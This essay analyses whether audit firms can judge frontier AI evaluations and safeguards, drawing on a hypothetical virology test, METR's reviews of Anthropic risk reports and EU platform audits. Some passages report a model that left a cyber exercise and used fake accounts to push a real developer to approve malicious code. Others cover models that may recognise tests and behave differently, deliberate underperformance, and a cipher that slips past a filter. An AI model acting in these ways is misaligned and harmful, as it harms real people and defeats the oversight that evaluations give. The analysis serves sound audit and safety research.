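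### Lead-auditor courses and ISACA's credential

Most people who want to lead ISO/IEC 42001 audits take a commercial course that usually lasts about five days, including an exam. The first day or so covers the standard and some basic ideas about AI. The rest teaches students to plan an audit, choose samples, interview people, record failures to meet the standard and chair the closing meeting. They often practise on the documents of an invented company. After they pass the exam, an accredited body must still check their knowledge and experience and watch them work before it can make them lead auditors.

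ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, launched a credential called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. At launch, candidates needed an audit or accounting qualification, such as a CPA licence, the Certified Internal Auditor title or ISACA's Certified Information Systems Auditor title. The ISACA title normally requires five years of relevant work, though study can replace some of it. ISACA did not require a background in machine learning. The exam had 90 multiple-choice questions and lasted two and a half hours.

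| Part of the syllabus | Weight | Approximate questions | Main topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI governance and risk | 33% | 30 | Policies, responsibilities, risk management, privacy, ethics |
| AI operations | 46% | 41 | Data, development, changes, supervision, testing, attacks on AI systems, incidents |
| AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | 19 | Planning, sampling, evidence, data analysis, reports |

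This is a sensible syllabus for an IT auditor whose employer has started using AI. The operations part includes testing and AI-specific attacks, so someone who passes should at least recognise the terms in an evaluation report. But multiple-choice questions can't show whether a candidate would notice that testers had given up too early. The credential doesn't entitle anyone to sign an AICPA opinion or issue an accredited certificate, and neither scheme requires auditors to hold it.

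### A security auditor reviews the virology test

A hypothetical security auditor has 12 years of experience in SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 work and recently passed a five-day course on ISO/IEC 42001. She isn't a CPA. Her firm asks her to assess the virology developer's test of its latest model. Whether she may proceed depends mainly on what the firm has promised to conclude.

| What she is asked to do | May she proceed? | Reason |
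| --- | --- | --- |
| Help examine whether the developer followed its testing procedure, under AICPA standards | Yes, under a licensed CPA | She knows how to test logs and approvals |
| Help examine whether the test can detect a dangerous ability, with no specialists | No | The team lacks knowledge of the subject matter |
| Do the same with a virologist and a model evaluator | Possibly | The partner must understand both fields well enough to set and judge the specialists' work |
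| Do the same under ISAE 3000 | Possibly | The partner also needs enough personal competence in the subject |
| Recount the test score from the logs, as an agreed-upon procedure | Yes, under a licensed CPA | She reports the count and gives no opinion on the test |
| Audit the developer's AI management system for a certificate | Yes, if the certification body finds her competent | She is auditing the process around the test |
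| Write a private review outside both schemes | Yes | Neither set of rules applies |

Three of the seven jobs need no knowledge of virology, and the private review needs none as far as these rules are concerned.

Suppose the test has 100 laboratory problems, so the model crosses the threshold if it matches the trained virologists on more than 50. The model matches them on 44, does worse on 36 and refuses to answer the other 20. The developer's testers mistakenly count the refusals as failures and report a score of 44%, below the threshold. But the model matched the virologists on 44 of the 80 problems it tried, or 55%. If it would do equally well on the other 20, anyone who could get around its refusals would have a model above the threshold.

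She could easily confirm the reported score by checking that the developer tested the right model, counting 44 matches in the logs and seeing that 44 is less than 50. A careful auditor might also ask about the 20 refusals. The developer's staff could tell her that a safe model should refuse dangerous requests. To reject that answer, she has to know that the test is supposed to measure what the model can do, and that users sometimes find ways past refusals. She would not have learned that in 12 years of checking access logs, though an evaluator could explain it in five minutes.

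Hiring only a virologist might not be enough. A virologist can tell the partner whether the problems resemble real laboratory work and whether the grading was fair, but may know no more than she does about how to test a model. The partner has to realise that she needs experts in both virology and model testing before she can hire them. The requirement to understand the field matters most at this step, and a partner can fail to meet it without knowing.

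Several people might review the work after her:

- The accounting firm may appoint a second senior person to review the engagement, although the standards don't require this for every job. According to AICPA's *SQMS No. 2*, that reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgements and conclusions, but isn't meant to check whether the entire engagement complies with professional standards. If the team never treated the refusals as a significant judgement, the reviewer may never hear about them.
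- The firm's own quality staff inspect a selection of completed work. Journal of Accountancy's *New SSAE caps standards related to quality management* reported that firms had until 15 December 2025 to set up new quality systems, which AICPA's *SQMS No. 1* governs. Quality staff could notice that nobody on the team had a background in model testing, which would be a useful catch, but probably wouldn't find the counting error.
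- On the certification side, the person who decides on the certificate reads the audit report and sees that the developer has a testing process and followed it. The accreditation body might later pick the same file and check that the certification body had assessed her competence properly. Neither has any reason to mark the virology problems again.

Peer review is the accounting profession's main outside check on work that the PCAOB doesn't inspect. About every three years, accountants from another firm examine a firm's quality system and a sample of its engagements, then rate the firm pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. State boards rely on these reviews. Minnesota's rules, for example, accept reviews carried out under the AICPA's standards (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Peer Review Standards*, 2018).

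Peer reviewers must sample certain kinds of work if the firm does any, including SOC 2 examinations. A one-off examination of a virology test isn't a category of its own, so the reviewers might not choose it. If they did, they would probably be accountants too, and they might review it two years after the developer had released the model. Minnesota also accepts PCAOB inspections for its peer review requirement, with some exceptions. Those inspections cover audits of listed companies and brokers, so they would be very unlikely to include the virology test. A Big Four firm still needs a peer review of its other work to satisfy the AICPA.

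A peer reviewer could more easily detect that the firm should not have taken the job. The file should show who was on the team and why the partner thought they knew enough. If it shows that a security auditor gave an opinion on biological risk after a five-day course, an accountant with no scientific training could see the problem. The reviewer would then have found a breach of the competence rule, but would still not know that the model was above the threshold.

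The developer's own evaluators are the most likely to discover the counting error, since they have read the transcripts and may already have argued about the refusals. The security auditor doesn't need to be an expert to interview them, and she should do it without their manager in the room.

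## Whether control testing can judge model evaluations and safeguards

Suppose the virology developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its evidence is that the model matched the virologists on fewer than half of the laboratory problems. A reviewer should ask at least nine questions before believing the claim.

| Records can answer | Repeating the test can answer | Research judgement has to answer |
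| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the developer test the same model it released, and do so before the release? | Does a second run give about the same score? | Did the testers draw out everything the model can do? |
| Did it report every run? | Does the score change if someone rewords the problems slightly? | Did the model recognise the test and behave differently? |
| Did it apply the threshold it had published? | Does the grading program mark answers correctly? | Is half of the problems the right threshold? |

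Someone trained in control testing can start checking the records straight away. Repeating the test requires engineers, computing time and access to the model. Answering the judgement questions requires people who could have designed the test, and even they sometimes don't know the answer.

### Checking the records

It is often hard to know whether records are complete, as Anthropic found when it looked for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first had AI search about 141,000 transcripts, and it reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million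 that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

Financial auditors have long looked for unrecorded sales by starting from the delivery notes instead of the sales ledger. An auditor at a frontier developer could look for omitted test runs in the same way, by checking that every large test run in the records of computing use appears in the list of results. I suspect an accountant would think of this sooner than a machine-learning researcher would.

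Specialists also do clerical checks that don't require a background in AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusions in Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey on how people used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

Checking whether a developer applied its threshold depends on how precisely anyone can measure the quantity the threshold is set on. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the company's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one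 of Anthropic's leading indicators.

An auditor who compared 1.97 with 2 would correctly record the result as "below". METR's staff, who had read the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. The comparison with the threshold therefore needed research judgement.

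### Turning promises into controls

A reviewer can't test a safety framework until somebody has decided what its promises mean. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The least demanding option is to grade each promise as written, perhaps as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". Outsiders can easily match the grades to the published framework, but two honest reviewers could grade a vague promise differently. For example, one of the paper's sample promises is to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", which a developer could arguably keep by emailing one colleague and one professor.

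The developer can instead turn each promise into an objective with several controls that a reviewer marks yes or no. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the company releases the model. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.) The controls are:

- two named people who monitor the safety case
- a procedure for the on-call engineer to escalate incidents
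- a system for product managers to sort feedback from users
- a review of the possible threats every quarter
- a meeting about the safety case after each release

The reviewer then tests a random set of controls for each objective, which is ordinary work for an accountant. But a developer could pass all five controls with a wrong safety case if neither of the two monitors knows enough to notice the error. If the company's original promise was vague, whoever writes the controls also decides what it means. Homewood and colleagues expect the company or a professional services firm to write the controls, and a firm that did so would be poorly placed to audit them afterwards.

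The remaining option is to grade processes by their maturity, on a scale from 1 ("reactive") to 5 ("optimized"), with level 3 as the usual target. Homewood and colleagues apply the scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 3, the company has fully described its forecasting process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in management decisions. It has to measure the forecasts' accuracy only at level 4, and the forecasts have to be good only at level 5. A company could therefore reach the usual target with forecasts that are always wrong. A vague promise makes this worse, because the company can develop an orderly process without anyone deciding what it should achieve.

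Of the paper's three recommended packages, the minimal one grades the framework as written and the other two use controls. None uses maturity grades. Preferring controls to maturity grades seems right, since a control at least gives the reviewer a definite fact to check.

Real frameworks have contained promises that no method could test well. OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative" in its first framework, and Anthropic wrote in its own that it "may" ask outside experts for input before final decisions. An auditor can't fail a company for not doing something it only said it might do. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which state what would trigger an action. They also suggest that reviewers list the promises that remain too vague to test.

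An audit firm could write that list now, with almost no knowledge of AI. The accord's companies have until the end of January to adopt their minimum standards, so an auditor appointed in December could point out untestable wording before the companies are audited against it. The companies would have to do the redrafting themselves.

### Running the test again

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is a guide to outside testing, based on the practices of the forum's member developers. It therefore gives the views of companies that would pay for the audits, but it is fairly frank about what outsiders can and can't confirm.

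Assessors occasionally repeat a developer's whole set of tests, but more often they repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and developers often struggle to provide all of these. Repeat runs have exposed programming errors, biased scoring and models whose answers change when someone slightly rewords a question. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can also change the result.

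A repeat score will rarely match the original exactly. If a model had a 48% chance of matching the virologists on each of 100 problems, a rerun would put it above the threshold of 50 about three times in ten by chance alone. An auditor used to getting the same total every time would have to learn that a different score isn't necessarily an error. Developers would also need to understand that a score of 48 is weak evidence that the model's true success rate is below 50%.

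Most of this is careful engineering, and a large audit firm could hire people to do it. The forum also wants assessors to know the subject, so that a biologist would check biological tests. Subject knowledge matters a lot if people grade the answers by hand, but less if the auditor only reruns a program with a fixed answer key.

A faithful rerun also repeats any mistake in the test's design. It would confirm the 44% score of the developer that counted 20 refusals as failures, because the same program would count the refusals the same way. To catch such a mistake, someone has to read the method and judge whether the test measures what the developer says it does. The forum calls this a methodology review and says it requires deep expertise in both evaluation and the risk concerned.

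### What a clean sample proves

Auditors usually test controls on a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 25 release approvals at random from a large number and finds all of them in order. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁵. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 11%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 11%. If one of the 25 approvals is missing, the limit rises to nearly 18%. With 300 items and no failures, it drops to about 1%. When no items fail, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of items tested.

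Random samples can also reveal holes in a safeguard's coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, noted that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts text and can flag or block dangerous requests. If a gap like that left 2% of requests unchecked, a random sample of 25 requests would miss it about 60% of the time, and a sample of 300 less than 1% of the time. A routine controls test could therefore be valuable, provided the auditor sampled from all the traffic and not just the part the developer believed it was filtering.

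A low failure rate is not reassuring when someone is trying to get past the filter. Suppose a filter fails on 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops 1,000 attempts in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An attacker could make that many attempts in an afternoon with a simple program, and would almost certainly get through.

| Random checks with no failures | Highest failure rate consistent with them (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
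| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 11% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

Even 58,000 clean checks would be enough only if the attacker also picked requests at random. A filter might block every plainly worded request about pathogens but let through any request written in a particular cipher. If one ordinary request in ten million uses the cipher, an auditor sampling customer traffic will almost certainly never see one and will correctly report a tiny failure rate, even though an attacker who discovers the cipher would get through every time.

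A thief needs only one open account, which sampling can miss, so careful companies also pay penetration testers to try to break in. Homewood and colleagues note that security audit firms typically offer such tests. The equivalent for AI is a team that tries to get harmful answers past the safeguards. Its results are better evidence of how much effort an attack takes than of how often the safeguards fail. If four testers spend three weeks on a filter without getting past it, the strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on how skilled they were and what help they had, neither of which an auditor can learn from a sampling table.

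### Did the testers find everything the model can do?

METR is among the most experienced organisations at testing what models can do, and it has begun to run out of tests that are hard enough. In June 2026, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

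By September, METR was relying mainly on the developer's material. For its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and METR's own earlier findings. It also had access to the model for 10 business days to run a few of its own tests.

An accountant would recognise most of this as the kind of evidence that supports limited assurance. An accounting firm could collect the same 212 scores and hold the same interview, but it would struggle to tell which scores were relevant to research ability, or which questionnaire answers were hard to reconcile with how earlier models had behaved.

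### Did the model recognise the test?

The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A tester who checked only five of the 43 runs would have had nearly a 30% chance of missing all nine.

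XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. The difference matters for safety because a model that behaves well only under test may behave badly afterwards. The developer and a government institute both have the test results and still disagree, and auditors have no established procedure for settling the question.

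In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, because a model that knows it is being tested may not show the behaviour the testers are looking for.

### Is the threshold right?

A well-run test can still measure the wrong ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test on pathogens, which may show whether a model can help make a weapon or only whether it knows general microbiology. It also warns of tests so easy that they can't separate today's abilities from dangerous ones, and of tests so hard that a dangerous model could fail them.

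Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. An auditor can establish which version applied at release and who approved the change. Deciding whether a new weapons threshold is better than the old one requires judging how much help an amateur would need to build such a weapon, and virologists may disagree about that.

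### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

One of METR's 2026 reviews shows how specialists handle such questions when they have to reach a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the danger that models might act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this misalignment was low as of July. It supported the conclusion with eight claims, including these:

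- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment does exist, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.
- Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

Reviewers can't mark these yes or no because they have to judge how well the evidence supports each claim and whether the conclusion would still hold if one claim failed. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a holistic review and says it involves looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

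Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more material for its 2025 review of a pilot report, when Anthropic also supplied a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter any conclusion.

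The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

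An auditor who had spent the same weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring controls would have examined something that hardly contributed to METR's conclusion. The work could still have been useful, because monitoring will matter more as models improve and limited capability stops being a reason for comfort. METR's agreement about the July models is weak evidence about their successors.

In its May review, METR had also separated whether a claim was true from how well it was supported. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations. An accountant who finds the client's evidence insufficient can qualify the opinion or decline to give one. That would have been a respectable result in May, but the board would have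 learned less from it than from METR's answer.

The October review is still three people's reading of a single document. Nobody can easily check whether they were right, because Anthropic could also have avoided a catastrophe by luck if the risk had been moderate.

### How far experts and AI models agree

Expert judgement would be easier to rely on if experts usually agreed. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured something close to this in *TASTE*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They asked AI models to choose between 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing.

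The best model's 60% is weaker evidence of judgement than it seems. It amounts to about 55 matches on 92 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Because this was the best of the models in the study, its score also partly reflects luck. AI models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, so either this kind of judgement doesn't improve with those skills or the labels partly reflect the preferences of a particular group of experts. Other researchers published two more tests of research judgement in October, *rTaste* (2026) and *TasteVal* (2026). *TasteVal* compares AI systems with human experts.

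The human figure is more troubling for an audit firm. If it carried over to audits, a qualified reviewer would differ from the expert answer on nearly one question in four, and the audit opinion would depend partly on whom the client had hired.

Reviewers would probably agree more in an audit than when judging proposals, because a finished evaluation comes with transcripts, scores and computer code, while a proposal describes work not yet done. Two reviewers who disagree about 20 refusals can read them, though they may still disagree about whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

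### What an audit firm could take on

A competent controls auditor with access to the records could start on them in December. The auditor could give reasonable assurance that the developer tested the model it released, reported all its runs, compared clear scores with the published threshold and kept its filter running on all the traffic it was meant to cover. These are modest conclusions, but Anthropic's missing transcripts and the gap in its classifier show that even a developer with a large safety staff makes mistakes in these areas.

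Audit firms can learn to repeat tests. If the tests have a fixed answer key, my guess is that a firm that hired five or ten good engineers could repeat them competently within a year. At first, the firm should report the results as agreed-upon procedures, without giving an opinion on the model. Its penetration testers could probably retrain to attack safeguards in about the same time, working alongside people who already do it.

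Accountants could also learn to spot common flaws in an evaluation from a checklist covering how the developer counted refusals, how many tries the model got at each problem, and whether it could use the tools that an attacker would give it. With such a checklist, they would have caught the virology developer's mistake. But the checklist would not cover flaws that nobody had met before, and there will be many of those in a field this young.

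Nobody can yet reliably find the upper limit of a model's abilities when it is too capable for the available tests, or tell whether a model behaves well because it was trained well or because it recognises the test. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities also remain matters of opinion. Adding METR's staff to an accounting firm's team would produce a better-informed best guess with its doubts spelled out, which a board should want, but it would not support reasonable assurance that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability.

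If a weaker model can't do the easy steps that come before a dangerous task, even with expert help, a reviewer can be fairly confident that it can't do the task. The Frontier Model Forum likewise thinks that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold. But the accord's six signatories include the companies building the world's strongest models, which are the most likely to be near a threshold.

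## How audit firms have performed in other technical fields

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. These reports, public since 2024, show how accountants audit machine-learning systems. The audits are the closest precedent for a frontier AI audit. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, most of the auditors are accounting firms, and they must judge, among other things, whether the company has understood and reduced the dangers of a system that outsiders can't easily inspect.

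These audit rules will soon cover a frontier AI developer. They apply to a service once it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*), and the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore need an auditor under European law as well as under the White House accord. Most platforms that joined the list in 2024 published their first audit in late 2025, so ChatGPT's probably won't appear before late 2027.

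### What the platform auditors had to judge

The DSA's legal conditions for audits are better than any in the accord. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains that auditors must have technical competence, including the ability to audit algorithms, and that platforms must give them access to all relevant data.

Some of the duties they audit are narrow, such as the duty to tell people promptly what a platform decided about content they reported. Others are very broad. Article 34 requires a platform to identify and assess "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to elections, and Article 35 requires it to take effective measures against them. Auditing the narrow duties is much like a compliance review of an AI developer, while auditing Articles 34 and 35 properly would require an adequacy review.

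EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*. Among the social networks, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. For the other two audits, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI. Many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*.

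### Systemic risk and recommender systems

Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly kept to procedure when assessing systemic risk. They checked that the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a measure and had its paperwork in order. The Act also requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one, but they did not decide whether a particular launch had needed one, which would have required them to propose a threshold.

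The auditors also took criteria from their clients. In the Facebook audit, EY used the text of the law and, where Facebook had one, "management's definition" of a vague term. For instance, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation by EY, and Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Meta that a definition was inadequate. The accord's companies are about to write their own minimum standards, so their auditors could easily be in the same position.

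Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, are the part of a platform most like an AI model. EY wrote in its report on YouTube that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors tested three of the more technical duties on four platforms.

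| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let users change how the system recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence on all the changes during the year |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", with no method or figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Withheld a conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, which left age checks unexamined |
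| Don't target ads using sensitive data such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers couldn't select such categories | Relied on the advertiser's contractual responsibility | Tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, and TikTok got a worse result than YouTube, which received a favourable conclusion on an accuracy claim with no number. None of the advertising checks could show whether the system reached the same people by inference, for example by targeting users who watch many videos about insulin.

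Solarova and colleagues, who develop such methods themselves, want auditors to create artificial users and watch how the algorithm treats them. They read only the public versions of four reports, so the confidential annexes may describe more testing. But outsiders have found real problems in roughly this way. Researchers found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. Campaigners complained that when Facebook users switched off profiling, it didn't stay off. EY's audit didn't raise this problem. Finding it would have required a test account and some patience, but not much expertise in machine learning.

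### Negative and withheld conclusions

The overall results look harsh. In the second round, published in late 2025, auditors gave 19 of 23 platforms a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Stripchat's was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. In the first round, 16 of 19 were negative. (Compact's *From regulation to reality*, by KPMG staff, counted 18, probably by including two reports with no overall opinion.)

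One failed duty is generally enough to make the whole opinion negative, though. In the second round, only 6% of conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11% a year earlier, and 79% were positive.

| Duty (second round) | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
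| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Explain how the recommender system works | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Auditors were toughest on late or incomplete notices, which they can count. They preferred to make comments when assessing systemic risk, and KPMG reports that they mostly asked for more formal processes and better documentation. The platforms may have handled systemic risk well but documented it poorly. The pattern is also what one would expect if the auditors were good at checking facts but reluctant to judge whether a measure was adequate.

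Some of KPMG's findings count in the auditors' favour. For recommender systems, no platform's controls were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone, so they also did substantive testing, checking the result directly instead of the procedure meant to produce it. The share of negative conclusions on recommender duties fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% the year before. KPMG attributes this to better compliance, but it audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in the system looking successful.

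Wikipedia's results suggest that the auditor's method matters a good deal. The same auditor gave Wikipedia no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of negative conclusions of any platform in the second. Part of the increase comes from KPMG's counting, because the auditor judged Wikipedia by whole articles of the law and KPMG applied each result to every duty in the article. Even so, Wikipedia seems unlikely to have got that much worse in a year.

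A bigger problem is that auditors in the first round declined to give an opinion on systemic risk at Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress because the Commission was investigating them. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong, had advised auditors to do this in many cases, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel sees no legal basis for the practice. Withholding opinions also removes the best available test of the auditors' competence, since a Commission decision would show whether they had been right.

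FTI ignored that advice in its audit of X and gave negative conclusions on systemic risk despite an open investigation. X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the second round. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Clients' power to replace an auditor they dislike is a payment issue, but the episode also bears on competence. FTI, a consulting firm, had no obvious advantage over EY in machine learning. It found more partly because it was willing to reach a conclusion, and perhaps also because X complied less than other platforms.

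The third round was still coming out at the start of December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026) reported in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI had found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument, which shows that an auditor paid by the client can make a substantive judgement about a safeguard and repeat it a year later.

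The Commission has said fairly little about the audits themselves. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, writes that it and national regulators have used the reports to identify recurring risks. Albert noted that, as of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the withheld conclusions. In January 2026 it told members of the European Parliament that compliance with the Act remained unsatisfactory, as Tar (2026) reported in *Digital rulebook wins flagged by EU Commission as pressure rises*. This assessment of the platforms is somewhat at odds with the auditors' finding that platforms had fully met nearly four in five duties, although a few serious failures could outweigh many minor successes.

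Limited access doesn't explain much of this, since EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work. Limited expertise probably contributed to the thin testing of algorithms, but most of the weakness came from criteria that clients helped to write and from auditors' fear of committing themselves. Both problems would be almost the same under the accord, which has no regulator behind it. The technical task would be harder, because a model's dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone skilled looks for it, whereas a recommender system affects millions of people every day and leaves plenty of data.

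### PwC's assessments of Facebook's privacy programme

In 2011, Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which had accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. The consent order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments.

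The assessor had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and kind, and certify that they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 was favourable. Within that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned from press reports that data from a personality quiz had gone to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 300,000 people had installed the quiz, but Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz collect their friends' data too, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

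The published reports were heavily redacted, so it isn't publicly clear whether Facebook told PwC about this. PwC had noticed a related weakness in its first assessment, in 2013. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the assessment had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether two partners, Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, complied with its data policies. The redactions hid this finding from the public, and PwC's overall conclusion was still favourable.

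Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in a 2018 paper on FTC orders that people mistook these assessments for audits. They were attestations, which tested Facebook's own description of its controls. An accountant can test every control a company lists and find nothing wrong, even if the company has no effective control over what an app developer does with the data it has collected.

The FTC's later remedy suggests that it saw the problem similarly. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the 2012 order and required future assessors to gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely primarily on what management told them.

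PwC didn't need special knowledge of computing to ask what an outside app could collect and who checked afterwards. Its assessment of Facebook failed mainly because of its scope and criteria, and possibly because Facebook kept the incident from it. Audits of frontier AI developers could face very similar institutional problems. A developer could give its auditor a list of controls over a model's release that omits the internal use of unreleased models, and the auditor could accurately report that every control on the list worked. The technical problems are much less alike, because investigators can trace a data transfer more easily than they can establish what a model is able to do.

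### Accountants, engineers and consultants on sustainability reports

Companies that publish sustainability reports can hire an accounting firm, an engineering firm or a specialist consultancy to check claims such as how much carbon dioxide they emitted. This has let researchers compare accountants with technical rivals doing roughly the same work.

O'Dwyer and Owen (2005) analysed 41 assurance statements from reports shortlisted for a sustainability reporting award. The accountants were cautious and mostly limited themselves to checking whether the published information matched the underlying records. The consultants were more willing to evaluate the company's performance and suggest improvements. Management had a lot of control over what both groups examined. Perego (2009) scored assurance statements from companies in several countries and found a similar split. The Big Four did better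 on the format of the statement and the procedures it described, while other assurers did better on recommendations and opinions.

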